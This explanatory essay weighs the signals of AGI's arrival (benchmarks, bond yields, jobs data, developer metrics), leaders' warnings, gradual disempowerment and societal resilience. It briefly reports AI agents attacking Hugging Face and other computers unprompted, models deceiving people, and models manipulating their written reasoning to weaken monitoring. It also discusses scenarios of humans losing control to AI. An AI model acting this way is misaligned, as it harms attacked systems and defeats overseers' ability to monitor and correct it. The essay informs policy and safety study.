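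A high score can mislead in the other direction, because the games have fixed rules and a definite end, and most jobs have neither. ARC Prize said both before and after the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same overall score as its predecessor, and found that it did worse on a set of economically valuable tasks. The company rebuilt its index with harder tasks the next day, so that result soon became outdated too.

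OpenAI also kept changing its figures. According to The Next Web, Fortune compared saved copies of the launch post and found five altered results. Astra's rate of made-up answers, for instance, went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back within a short time. Some testers consider such changes normal in the last hours before a launch. Even so, a government could hardly base a decision on figures that change this much so quickly.

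Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, have proposed a broader test of ten very different tasks, such as writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar and mastering a new video game within hours. They would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Training a system for ten unrelated tasks is harder than training it for one kind of puzzle, and because they chose the tasks in advance, nobody can raise the standard after a machine has passed. The cutoff is still arbitrary, since a system that did seven of the ten tasks and could also run a hospital would fail.

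Ability tests can give earlier signals than anything in the economy because testers can publish a score on the day a system is released. But test makers are not much better than others at predicting what will come next. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more moves than people even when they solved a game. With OpenAI's features switched on, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96 percent of levels. Outside tests also can't give warning of a system that its developer keeps private.

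### Real interest rates

Halperin prefers to look at real interest rates, which are interest rates adjusted for inflation. He finds share prices hard to interpret because they depend on many things besides AI's abilities. For example, competition between laboratories could reduce their profits, and higher interest rates would lower the present value of the remaining profits. The real interest rate on long-term government bonds should respond more directly to what investors expect from AI.

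The reasoning starts from a standard rule in economics:

r = ρ + γg

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the rate at which people expect their consumption to grow. ρ (rho) is impatience, the return people want just for waiting, and γ (gamma) is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. If most people feel that way, people want to borrow more than others will lend until the interest rate rises.

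Suppose that ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1. If expected growth rises from 2 percent to 10 percent, the real interest rate rises from 1 + 1 × 2 = 3 percent to 1 + 1 × 10 = 11 percent, a change that would be hard to overlook.

Fear of AI raises interest rates, just as hope does. People who think they may not live to spend their savings will save less, as if they had become more impatient. If everyone came to believe that AI had a 2 percent chance of killing them each year, ρ would rise from 1 to about 3 percent and the interest rate from 3 to about 5 percent, even without faster growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument about hope and fear in an online essay and then in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). Because real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades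 or the markets were badly underestimating it.

Long-term bonds could give a very early warning if this is right. The yield on a 30-year bond is roughly the average of the yearly rates that investors expect over its life. If they expected ten years of 2 percent growth followed by twenty years of 10 percent growth, the 30-year real yield would be about

(10 × 3 + 20 × 11) ÷ 30 ≈ 8.3 percent.

The ten-year yield would still be 3 percent. A decade before the change reached the economy, an observer could use the gap between the two to estimate when investors expected it.

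In September 2026 there was no sign of anything like this. Halperin told Roytburg that real rates had climbed three to four percentage points since 2021. He attributed part of the rise to the largest technology companies' spending on AI, about 2 percent of GDP a year, but Astra had added very little.

However, the rule measures expected growth, and AGI can exist without raising it. Investors who were certain that AGI had arrived, but agreed with Altman that the economy has a lot of inertia, would hardly change what they pay for a ten-year bond. In the simulation by Jones and Tonetti, AI adds about 0.3 percentage points to yearly growth until 2040. With γ at 1, that would raise real rates by about 0.3 points, which is too little to notice next to the rise since 2021. Low interest rates are therefore decent evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth, but they are almost no evidence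 about whether AGI exists.

Economists also dispute the rule itself. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The rule assumes that an extra dollar would soon be worth little to people, which would be true if AI gave them more of what they already had. But if AI gave them new things to want, such as a treatment that added twenty healthy years, they might save eagerly for those things, and interest rates might not rise at all.

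### Bond yields when new models come out

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tried to infer investors' beliefs from how the bond market reacted to news. They took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They then measured how US government bond yields changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after.

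Under the rule, yields should have risen if new models made investors expect faster growth. They fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began ten to fifteen trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the model.

Bond yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi checked whether chance could explain the pattern. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of releases in each year, and measured the same changes around those dates. For a window of 15 trading days on either side, and after a correction for examining many bonds at once, chance would produce a result this extreme about 4 percent of the time. For the 30-day window the figure was about 13 percent, which most economists would not accept as proof. A test that makes weaker assumptions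 about when companies release models gave weaker results. The sample is also small, at thirty events, and leaving out some combinations of two or three makes the main result statistically insignificant.

Andrews and Farboodi also grouped the releases by how the expected date of general AI changed on the forecasting site Metaculus. The date moved closer at the time of 17 releases and further away at the time of 13. Yields fell much more around the 17 than around the 13. This is the study's best evidence that investors were reacting to AI, because there is no reason that the effect of unrelated events would match the changes in the forecast.

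What investors were thinking is much less clear. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, in a simple model with γ at 2, each release lowered either expected yearly growth by about 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or an end to scarcity) by about 0.098 points. The second number is twice the first because the rule multiplies growth by γ. Over 30 releases, the loss of growth would add up to about 1.5 points a year. For an economy that normally grows at 2 percent, this would mean that, because of AI, investors had stopped expecting most of its future growth. I doubt anyone believes that, and Andrews and Farboodi go on to look for other explanations.

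Halperin interprets the fall in yields as a sign that new models have, on average, disappointed investors. If so, yields should have fallen most around the releases that disappointed Metaculus forecasters, but they fell most around the releases that impressed them. Investors may judge models differently from these forecasters.

Another explanation is that AI could make the economy richer while making the people who buy safe bonds poorer. Workers who fear for their wages would save more, and they would save in government bonds because they own few shares. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent and the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. The simple rule, with the numbers used above, would put that rate at 12 percent. A year earlier, Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation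 Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) had found that expecting transformative AI would substantially raise interest rates. Since one economist can build reasonable models that give opposite answers, an official watching the bond market can't know which way to expect interest rates to move.

Investors may instead think that AI makes the American government a safer borrower. Lustig, Kung and Paron point out in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth brings in far more tax but adds little to government spending. By official estimates, when slower growth reduces revenue by a dollar, mandatory spending falls by only about eight cents. On this account, yields fall because investors have become more optimistic about growth. The price of insurance against an American default should then have dropped as well, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern there.

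Even the basic finding may depend on which models one counts. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren added models that anyone can download. Yields rose by about a tenth of a percentage point around the typical release of such a model, and with these models included, the total effect of all releases was hard to distinguish from zero. Andrews and Farboodi report that their own results change little when they add Meta and DeepSeek, which both make downloadable models.

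A fall in bond yields, or no change, could have many explanations, so neither would be good evidence that AGI hasn't arrived. A jump of several percentage points in long-term real rates would be more informative and would deserve attention, since few other peacetime events could cause one.

Halperin also helped run a survey of people ranging from members of the public to AI researchers. Most expected AI to add about half a percentage point to GDP growth, Roytburg reports. Over decades this would make a country much richer, but it would not be explosive growth. The results suggest that the calm bond market reflects what most people believe, including many who work on AI.

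### Work and output

Statistics on jobs and production measure what AI has done to the economy, so a rumour or a test setup that favours the model can't distort them. But they come out later than rumours and test results, and any one of them can fail to show a large change.

The first possible sign is wider adoption. The United States Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Fewer than 4 percent said yes in the autumn of 2023, and between 9 and 10 percent did two years later. Because the survey counts firms rather than how much work they give to AI, a bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer that has handed over its claims department. An insurer that went from the first kind of use to the second would not change the figure. The figure also depends on how the question is worded. It jumped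 when the Bureau began asking about any business function instead of only the production of goods and services, though firms had not suddenly changed how they worked.

Employment data could reveal more, especially data on people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University studied records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American firms. In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 13 percent relative to that of less exposed workers. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The researchers compared workers within the same firm to account for some firms doing badly overall. The result is consistent with AI doing the simple tasks that firms used to give to beginners.

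Critics reply that the timing proves little. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Beginners usually suffer first when firms stop hiring. The Budget Lab at Yale University found in 2025 that the labour market as a whole had shown no discernible disruption in the nearly three years since ChatGPT's release.

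Both findings can be true. If young workers in exposed jobs made up 1 percent of all workers, a 13 percent fall in their employment would lower total employment by 0.13 percent, which no one would notice in the monthly figures. And when a firm just hires fewer graduates, there are no layoffs or closures for journalists to report. A fall in youth employment in exposed jobs may well be the earliest sign in the labour market, but it takes years of data and a good comparison group to show that AI is the cause.

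Productivity, or output per hour of work, comes last among the possible signs. AGI would have to raise it to make a country richer, but it also moves with the business cycle. A firm that dismisses its least productive workers in a recession can raise its output per hour without any new technology. AI can also raise GDP before it does any useful work, because spending on data centres counts as investment while they are still being built.

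A rough calculation shows how long the wait could be. Suppose that yearly growth normally varies by about one percentage point around its trend. The average over *n* years then has a typical error of 1/√n points, and a careful statistician would want the change to be at least twice the error. If AI added half a point, as most people in Halperin's survey expect, the wait would be the *n* for which

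2 × 1/√n = 0.5, so *n* = 16 years.

If AI raised growth from 2 to 10 percent, a single year would be enough.

### What developers measure themselves

Since AI companies can use a new model before anyone else, their own records would probably show the effects of AGI months before any public statistic. A company can measure how much of its code AI writes, how long AI works on a research problem without help, or how much faster its staff finish a project with AI. Anthropic, for example, reported a fourfold gain in productivity with Mythos Preview.

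Such figures are easy to misread because more code does not necessarily mean more progress. Zvi reported in *AI #190* in October that the amount of code written at Anthropic was still rising exponentially, and that the company had built its own system to manage it. He also reported that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The shorter proof is more valuable, but counting lines would make it look like a 99.6 percent loss.

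OpenAI has proposed a different measure, perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of a text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that on 30 November OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests to set the thresholds at which companies must prove that their safeguards are good enough. OpenAI also promised to publish its own progress.

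Perplexity is useful as an early warning because a company can measure it during training, before anyone has built a product or even a harness. But it doesn't directly measure what a model can do. A small improvement in prediction might bring a large new ability or none, and two companies can't compare their results unless they use the same texts and split them into tokens in the same way.

The larger problem is that outsiders can't easily trust what companies say about their progress. A company gains from looking close to AGI when it is about to sell shares to the public and from looking far from it when it fears regulation, and it can be in both positions in the same year. Outsiders have had little means of checking, though this may be changing. OpenAI has begun to let some outside evaluators work inside the company, an arrangement that Zvi's *AI #195* calls "somewhat embedded". Evaluators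 could provide independent evidence about a company's claims if they could pick research tasks at random and see for themselves whether people or AI had done the work.

### Early warnings and late confirmation

Only the developers' measures and the ability tests could warn a society before AGI had spread, and neither is convincing alone. A company's report that AI now does most of its research might be advertising, and a perfect score on a set of games might reflect good software rather than general ability. If outsiders tested the same unreleased system and found that it could do the work the company described, the company's claim would be hard to dismiss. A jump in long-term interest rates could come even earlier, but it can't be relied on as a warning.

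Data on adoption, employment and productivity can mostly only confirm a change that is already under way. Youth employment figures may come early enough to help people who would otherwise train for vanishing jobs. Productivity figures won't, because they would show the change quickly only if growth were already explosive, and by then it would be obvious without them.

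## Why some leaders say society is not ready, even if little changes at first

The people who build the most advanced AI systems will probably see evidence of AGI before anyone else, and several of them say society is not ready for it. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, told Time magazine in April 2025 that AGI was coming soon and that he wasn't sure society was ready. In May 2026 he told Google's developer conference that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". He expected AGI around 2030, or possibly in 2029, and saw the coming year of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, as a practice run. He said in an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* that he had chosen provocative words on purpose. He also said his economist friends were still not taking AGI seriously enough.

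Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on readiness for AGI, left the company in October 2024. He wrote then that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready, and that the world wasn't either. He treated whether they would be ready in time as a separate question. A society that is unprepared now could still finish preparing before AGI arrives.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage". He expected humanity to receive "almost unimaginable power" and found it "deeply unclear" whether its social and political systems were mature enough to use it (quoted in Quartz). In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he was concerned "no one is prepared" for machine intelligence to keep rising this fast.

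### What they say is missing

Amodei's main complaint is that politics is too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. Many countries hold one general election every four years. In the same amount of time, he points out, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

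By September, Amodei (2026) also wanted to slow AI down, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it had begun to help build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He would let companies keep training models, but he wants them to take long enough over each one to make it safe, and he wants outsiders to confirm that they have.

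Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and break into computers, which is a good reason to give safety researchers an extra year or two to learn how to prevent this. It is less clear what parliaments, employers and schools would do with that time. Amodei hopes for public deliberation, but people have little reason to deliberate if they see little changing around them.

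Society also has no reliable way to check the systems for itself. In his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the securities industry funds and which polices brokers under government supervision. Any model that scored above certain thresholds on the body's chosen benchmarks would count as a frontier model, and its developer would share it with the body up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. They would update the tests perhaps every three months, and would eventually write secret ones so that developers couldn't train for them. Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had been shown to work,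 a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States.

Amodei wants a federal agency that can, from its first day, block the release of a model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's power to keep an unsafe aircraft on the ground. A voluntary body could start sooner, and Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped to have his running before the end of the year. But a company with a lot to hide would have little reason to volunteer. And because "up to 30 days" before launch sets no minimum, a developer could hand over a model the day before.

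Both proposals also depend on a release, so a company that kept AGI for its own research would have nothing to submit. The first step of Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* deals with this better. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with much the same access as employees, and would examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. In November 2026, Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

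Even evaluators with full access may find their methods becoming less reliable. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The company avoids rewarding or punishing this text in training, so that training does not teach the model to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning and are better at manipulating what they do write. Their reasoning is also increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI often has to supervise. He concludes that no laboratory understands its models well enough to keep growing them at full speed for much longer. He wants compulsory safety standards for continued development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

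The leaders offer much less on work and income. Hassabis asks what new economic models will help everyone thrive once machines have made most things plentiful, but answers only that technologists shouldn't decide this alone. Pachocki wants people to keep an intrinsic value in a world where AI could perform most tasks, but devotes his essay to safety, which he considers far more urgent. Amodei counts serious economic disruption among the risks of AI, but the five principles for legislation he listed in November don't address how to support families who lose their wages. The principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

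International coordination is the hardest of the four. Pachocki wants governments everywhere to make it a top priority, and Hassabis hopes other countries will build shared standards on the American ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants democracies to negotiate with authoritarian states, but also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. He is therefore asking China to slow down together with a rival that is trying to keep it behind. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called his plan an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which helps after an accident but doesn't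 slow development.

### How a quiet transition could do lasting harm

Most of these warnings are about sudden dangers such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without any such disaster, any AI system rebelling or any sudden jump in what AI can do. If they are right, an absence of disasters after AGI arrived would not show that society had been ready. Most of these researchers work at universities and research organisations rather than AI companies.

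Kulveit and colleagues begin by noting that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems can't run without people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have to keep enough people healthy, educated and reasonably content. The researchers think this dependence may do more than voting to make these systems serve people, and that people underrate it because they have never lived without it.

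In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60 percent of GDP, and consumer spending about 70 percent. People therefore do much of the producing and also decide much of what the economy produces. A calculation with invented numbers shows how they could lose that influence while getting richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers earn 60 and the owners of businesses 40, and everyone spends what they earn. AI then triples output, while the workers' share falls to 25 percent. Workers now earn

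0.25 × 300 = 75.

Workers could become a quarter richer while their share of all spending drops from 60 to 25 percent. Firms would then have less reason to make what workers want, even though every worker could afford more and GDP would be higher than ever.

At first, the owners would gain the influence that workers lost, resulting in inequality, a familiar problem. For humanity as a whole to lose influence, AI would also have to take over the owners' decisions about what to build, whom to hire and where to invest. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to bring this about. If AI makes better and faster decisions, a firm that insists on human approval will fall behind one that doesn't, and investors will move their money.

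The same reasoning applies to governments. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, attribute much of the growth of political rights to what states needed from their people. A state that wanted a productive economy and a motivated army had reason to build schools and share some power. A government that lives on oil revenue needs its people less. It doesn't have to bargain with taxpayers, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, other governments could be in a similar position.

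AI could also weaken people's last defence against their rulers. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. Automated forces would have no such ties, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it began. In a democracy the change could be much less dramatic. Elections would still take place on schedule, but ministers would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Crime might fall and public services might improve, so voters would have little reason to complain.

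Until now, a cultural idea that ruined the people who believed it tended to die out with their community. AI systems could keep such an idea in circulation without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues also think human culture could flourish and still lose influence. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but who remain marginal in the countries where they live.

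Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not correct one another. If governments taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for instance, the problem would move from the economy to the state. Citizens who once funded their government would depend on it for their living, so it would gain power over them just as they were losing power over it. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

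People could lose control in this process without anyone deciding that they should. A manager lets an AI system choose suppliers because it chooses better ones, and a minister lets another draft a regulation because it is faster. Some of the damage could come before the automation. If students and employers expect AI to take over a profession, they will stop investing in training for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people will make the AI more necessary. Governments that track wages could also get little warning. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all.

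The harm could be permanent because, even if people eventually notice and object, a strike achieves little when nobody needs the strikers' work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures, such as tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs firms and countries, the more reason they have to evade it. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

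### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Carnegie Mellon philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different way for small harms to end in catastrophe. Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence destroys humanity or its prospects, from accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Similarly, an electricity grid could lose a little spare capacity every year without customers noticing, until a storm it would once have survived blacks out the whole country.

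Kasirzadeh's example is a thought experiment set in 2040. Fake videos and tailored propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and governments of every kind watch their citizens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, though this figure is not a forecast. A society could perhaps manage any one of these problems, but together they make one another worse, because people who trust no source of information will find it hard to agree on how to protect the grid or support the unemployed. Kasirzadeh also allows for partial recoveries, which could persuade a government that the danger had passed.

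Her scenario requires different preparation from the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Backup power, trusted news and savings would make a collapse less likely and recovery easier, but they would do little about a gradual loss of human influence in which systems keep working and most people live comfortably.

### Would people really let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that the accounts include only feedback that makes the risks worse, and leave out the resistance that new technologies have usually met. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People who feared for their jobs or their freedom could organise, demand laws or refuse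 to use AI, any of which would change what happened next.

The objection is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh describes citizens who resist surveillance and governments that respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that people might not, because companies would use their growing power to shape policy and opinion, and countries that gave up the benefits of AI would lose ground to countries that didn't. Still, neither account explains why resistance should fail early on, while firms still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. During that period, unions, voters and consumers would still have most of their present power, but in a quiet transition they would also have the least visible reason to use it.

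Jedlička thinks that the expectation of AGI could itself disrupt society. A sound bank can fail if its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who believed that AI was about to take their work might cause a political upheaval before it had taken many jobs. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". It would make a quiet transition less likely, even if AGI itself changed little at first.

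Charles Jones's weak links give another reason for doubt, since people who do the last essential human tasks would keep their bargaining power. *Gradual Disempowerment* depends on AI becoming a better alternative to people in almost every role, and weak links could postpone that for decades. But they don't refute the argument, because the simple model with rising wages describes the same period, when the remaining human work is scarce and well paid until machines can do it too.

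It is also uncertain whether governments neglect people they don't need. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and many countries treat pensioners well although few pensioners work. Pensioners vote, which suggests that voting can protect people who contribute little labour. But Norway still taxes its citizens and relies on their work, and pensioners have children who pay taxes and serve in the army. No modern state has been able to do without most of its population, so history can't show whether voting alone would be enough to protect people.

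### The charge of self-interest

Many people suspect that the leaders' warnings serve their companies. A chief executive who says his product may soon be powerful enough to endanger civilisation is also telling investors that it is very powerful. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had confidentially submitted draft paperwork for a public share sale when Amodei called for a slowdown. Alberto reports that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing for the sale, and Quartz wrote that the January essay "also reads as a positioning statement".

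The proposals could benefit the leading companies too. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would appeal to whichever company is ahead. Under Hassabis's plan, the industry would mostly fund the body that tests it and would help design the first tests. He adds that the official title of Frontier Lab would carry "significant prestige", which might well help a company win customers.

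Critics also say that talk of future catastrophe draws regulators away from products people already use. In July, Axios compared proposals by Amodei, Hassabis and a third AI leader. All of them target a small class of very powerful models, and none calls for a broad crackdown. A company could meet every requirement for such models and still sell a chatbot that manipulates lonely teenagers or software that unfairly rejects job applicants. If Kasirzadeh is right, it is a mistake to separate present harms from future catastrophe, because manipulation, surveillance and job losses could eventually cause that catastrophe.

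There is also evidence against the charge. Hassabis would exempt models from start-ups and universities that fall below the frontier, and Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly asks lawmakers to spare smaller companies. Someone who wanted rules mainly to keep out new competitors would be unlikely to ask for that, though the exemption ends once a competitor catches up. Pachocki admits that OpenAI is losing its best method of checking its own models, which a company would not normally publicize. Letting outsiders work inside the company is also a risk, since they may find something embarrassing. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but this is his own account. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees only that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

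Zvi criticises Anthropic from the opposite side. He thinks the danger is greater than Amodei admits, that Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate", and that by racing towards superintelligence to set an example, it pushes its rivals to race too. Kulveit, Kasirzadeh and most of their colleagues have no AI model to sell, and some of the outcomes they warn of are worse than any the chief executives propose to deal with.

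Self-interest is therefore a good reason to distrust the design of the proposals, especially the rules on who pays the testers and who writes the tests. It is a much weaker reason to reject the warnings, because people without that interest have reached similar conclusions through different arguments.

### Whether both claims can be true

Society can be unready for AGI even if people notice little change at first, because readiness depends on what institutions can do. Three years could pass with little visible change and still no independent testing or plan for lost wages. Society would then be just as unready, and it would have lost the easiest years in which to prepare. If *Gradual Disempowerment* is right, life could even improve during those years while people lost the means to correct mistakes later. Altman holds both views. In August he was grateful for a slow economy, and in September,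 as The Indian Express reports, he agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier".

The claims do conflict over speed. Hassabis expects AGI to have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. That would mean a hundred times as much change in an average year, and daily life could not stay surprisingly constant for long at that pace. The claims also conflict over the value of a delay. Slowing the technology by a year might help society a great deal if the effects of AGI could come within months, but it would help less if inertia will hold them back for years, and it would postpone the cures for diseases that Amodei expects from AI.

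His own forecast about a swarm of AI agents will soon test this, since it covers March to September 2027. An attack across the whole internet would end any quiet transition. The absence of an attack would be weaker evidence that the transition will stay quiet, because a swarm might be able to attack without doing so, or better defences might have stopped it.

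## Institutions: noticing, responding and recovering

AI agents have already broken into computers that nobody asked them to attack, so institutions have begun to find out how well they cope. A prepared institution watches what AI systems can do, notices when something has gone wrong, decides who should act, contains the harm, restores the service and revises its rules, in that order.

A hospital's security staff, for example, might know that AI agents can now find weaknesses in old software. They hear that an agent has broken into the appointment system of another hospital, which uses the same program. Their own hospital has already authorised the duty manager to disconnect the system without asking the board, so she does it within the hour. Receptionists book appointments on paper while technicians rebuild the system from a copy they keep off the network, and the hospital later replaces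 the program. But if nobody tells the hospital about the first break-in, it has no reason to switch to paper. It might not notice even a break-in to its own system, because an agent that only reads files leaves the appointments working.

Societal resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested. Two incidents in June and July 2026 tested some of these efforts.

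### Avoiding, defending and remedying

A society can reduce the harm from AI by limiting what AI systems will do and who can use them, or by changing the world around them. A developer takes the first approach when it trains a model to refuse requests for malware, or sells it only to customers it has checked. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) argues that governments should do much more of the second, which it calls adaptation. Adaptation takes AI's abilities and their spread as given and tries to reduce the damage, as sea walls reduce flooding without cutting carbon emissions.

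They expect control over the systems to weaken as training gets cheaper. In 2020 the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Twenty-nine organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 by 2024. A government that can supervise a handful of companies can't supervise everyone who could afford to train a model at such prices. Small teams can also cheaply strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

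Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain. Someone develops an AI ability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use does initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Adaptation can break the chain at any of the last three links. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write convincing personal emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping someone will give away a password. The firm can make the attempt harder by keeping staff names and contact details off its website (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise such emails and let only a few people open the most sensitive files (defence). It can also keep false designs on its servers, so a thief who gets in can't tell which designs are real (remedy).

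These measures multiply one another's effects. With invented numbers, if criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5 percent succeed and each success costs $200,000, the yearly loss is

1,000 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $10 million.

If the firm halves the attempts, the success rate and the cost of each success, the loss falls to

500 × 0.025 × $100,000 = $1.25 million.

Three fairly weak measures have together removed seven eighths of the loss. But if better AI lets criminals make 4,000 attempts instead of 500, the loss returns to $10 million. Adaptations are only sufficient for a given level of AI, so a society has to keep adapting for as long as AI improves.

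Bernardi and colleagues apply the scheme to election manipulation, attacks on infrastructure, and a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. Some of the remedies they suggest are much better understood than others. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections, and hospitals already have backup generators. For the loss of control, which resembles the process in *Gradual Disempowerment*, they suggest having a government agency remove harmful AI systems from important roles, much as antitrust authorities undo corporate decisions that hurt consumers. Nobody knows how well that would work, and it relies on the government not having come to depend on the same systems.

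To adapt, a society has to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out, measure the result and start again. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep doing this. They note that countries took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. People in different sectors may understand the problem differently, the responsible agencies may lack money or skill, and governments may fail to coordinate. AI also makes the first step, identifying the risk, more difficult because it often contributes to harm less directly than cigarettes do.

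### Measuring how ready a country is

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, by Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), attempts to measure resilience before a shock. It assesses a country's vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. In a city prone to earthquakes, old brick buildings would be part of its vulnerability, ambulances would be part of its coping capacity, and a programme to strengthen the buildings would be part of its adaptive capacity.

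No one can observe these capacities directly, so Gandhi and colleagues choose indicators for each. For cyberattacks, they suggest measuring vulnerability by how much a country relies on digital services, coping capacity by how fast organisations install security updates, and adaptive capacity by how many follow good security practice. Their similar list for chemical and biological attacks includes hospital beds and stocks of medicines.

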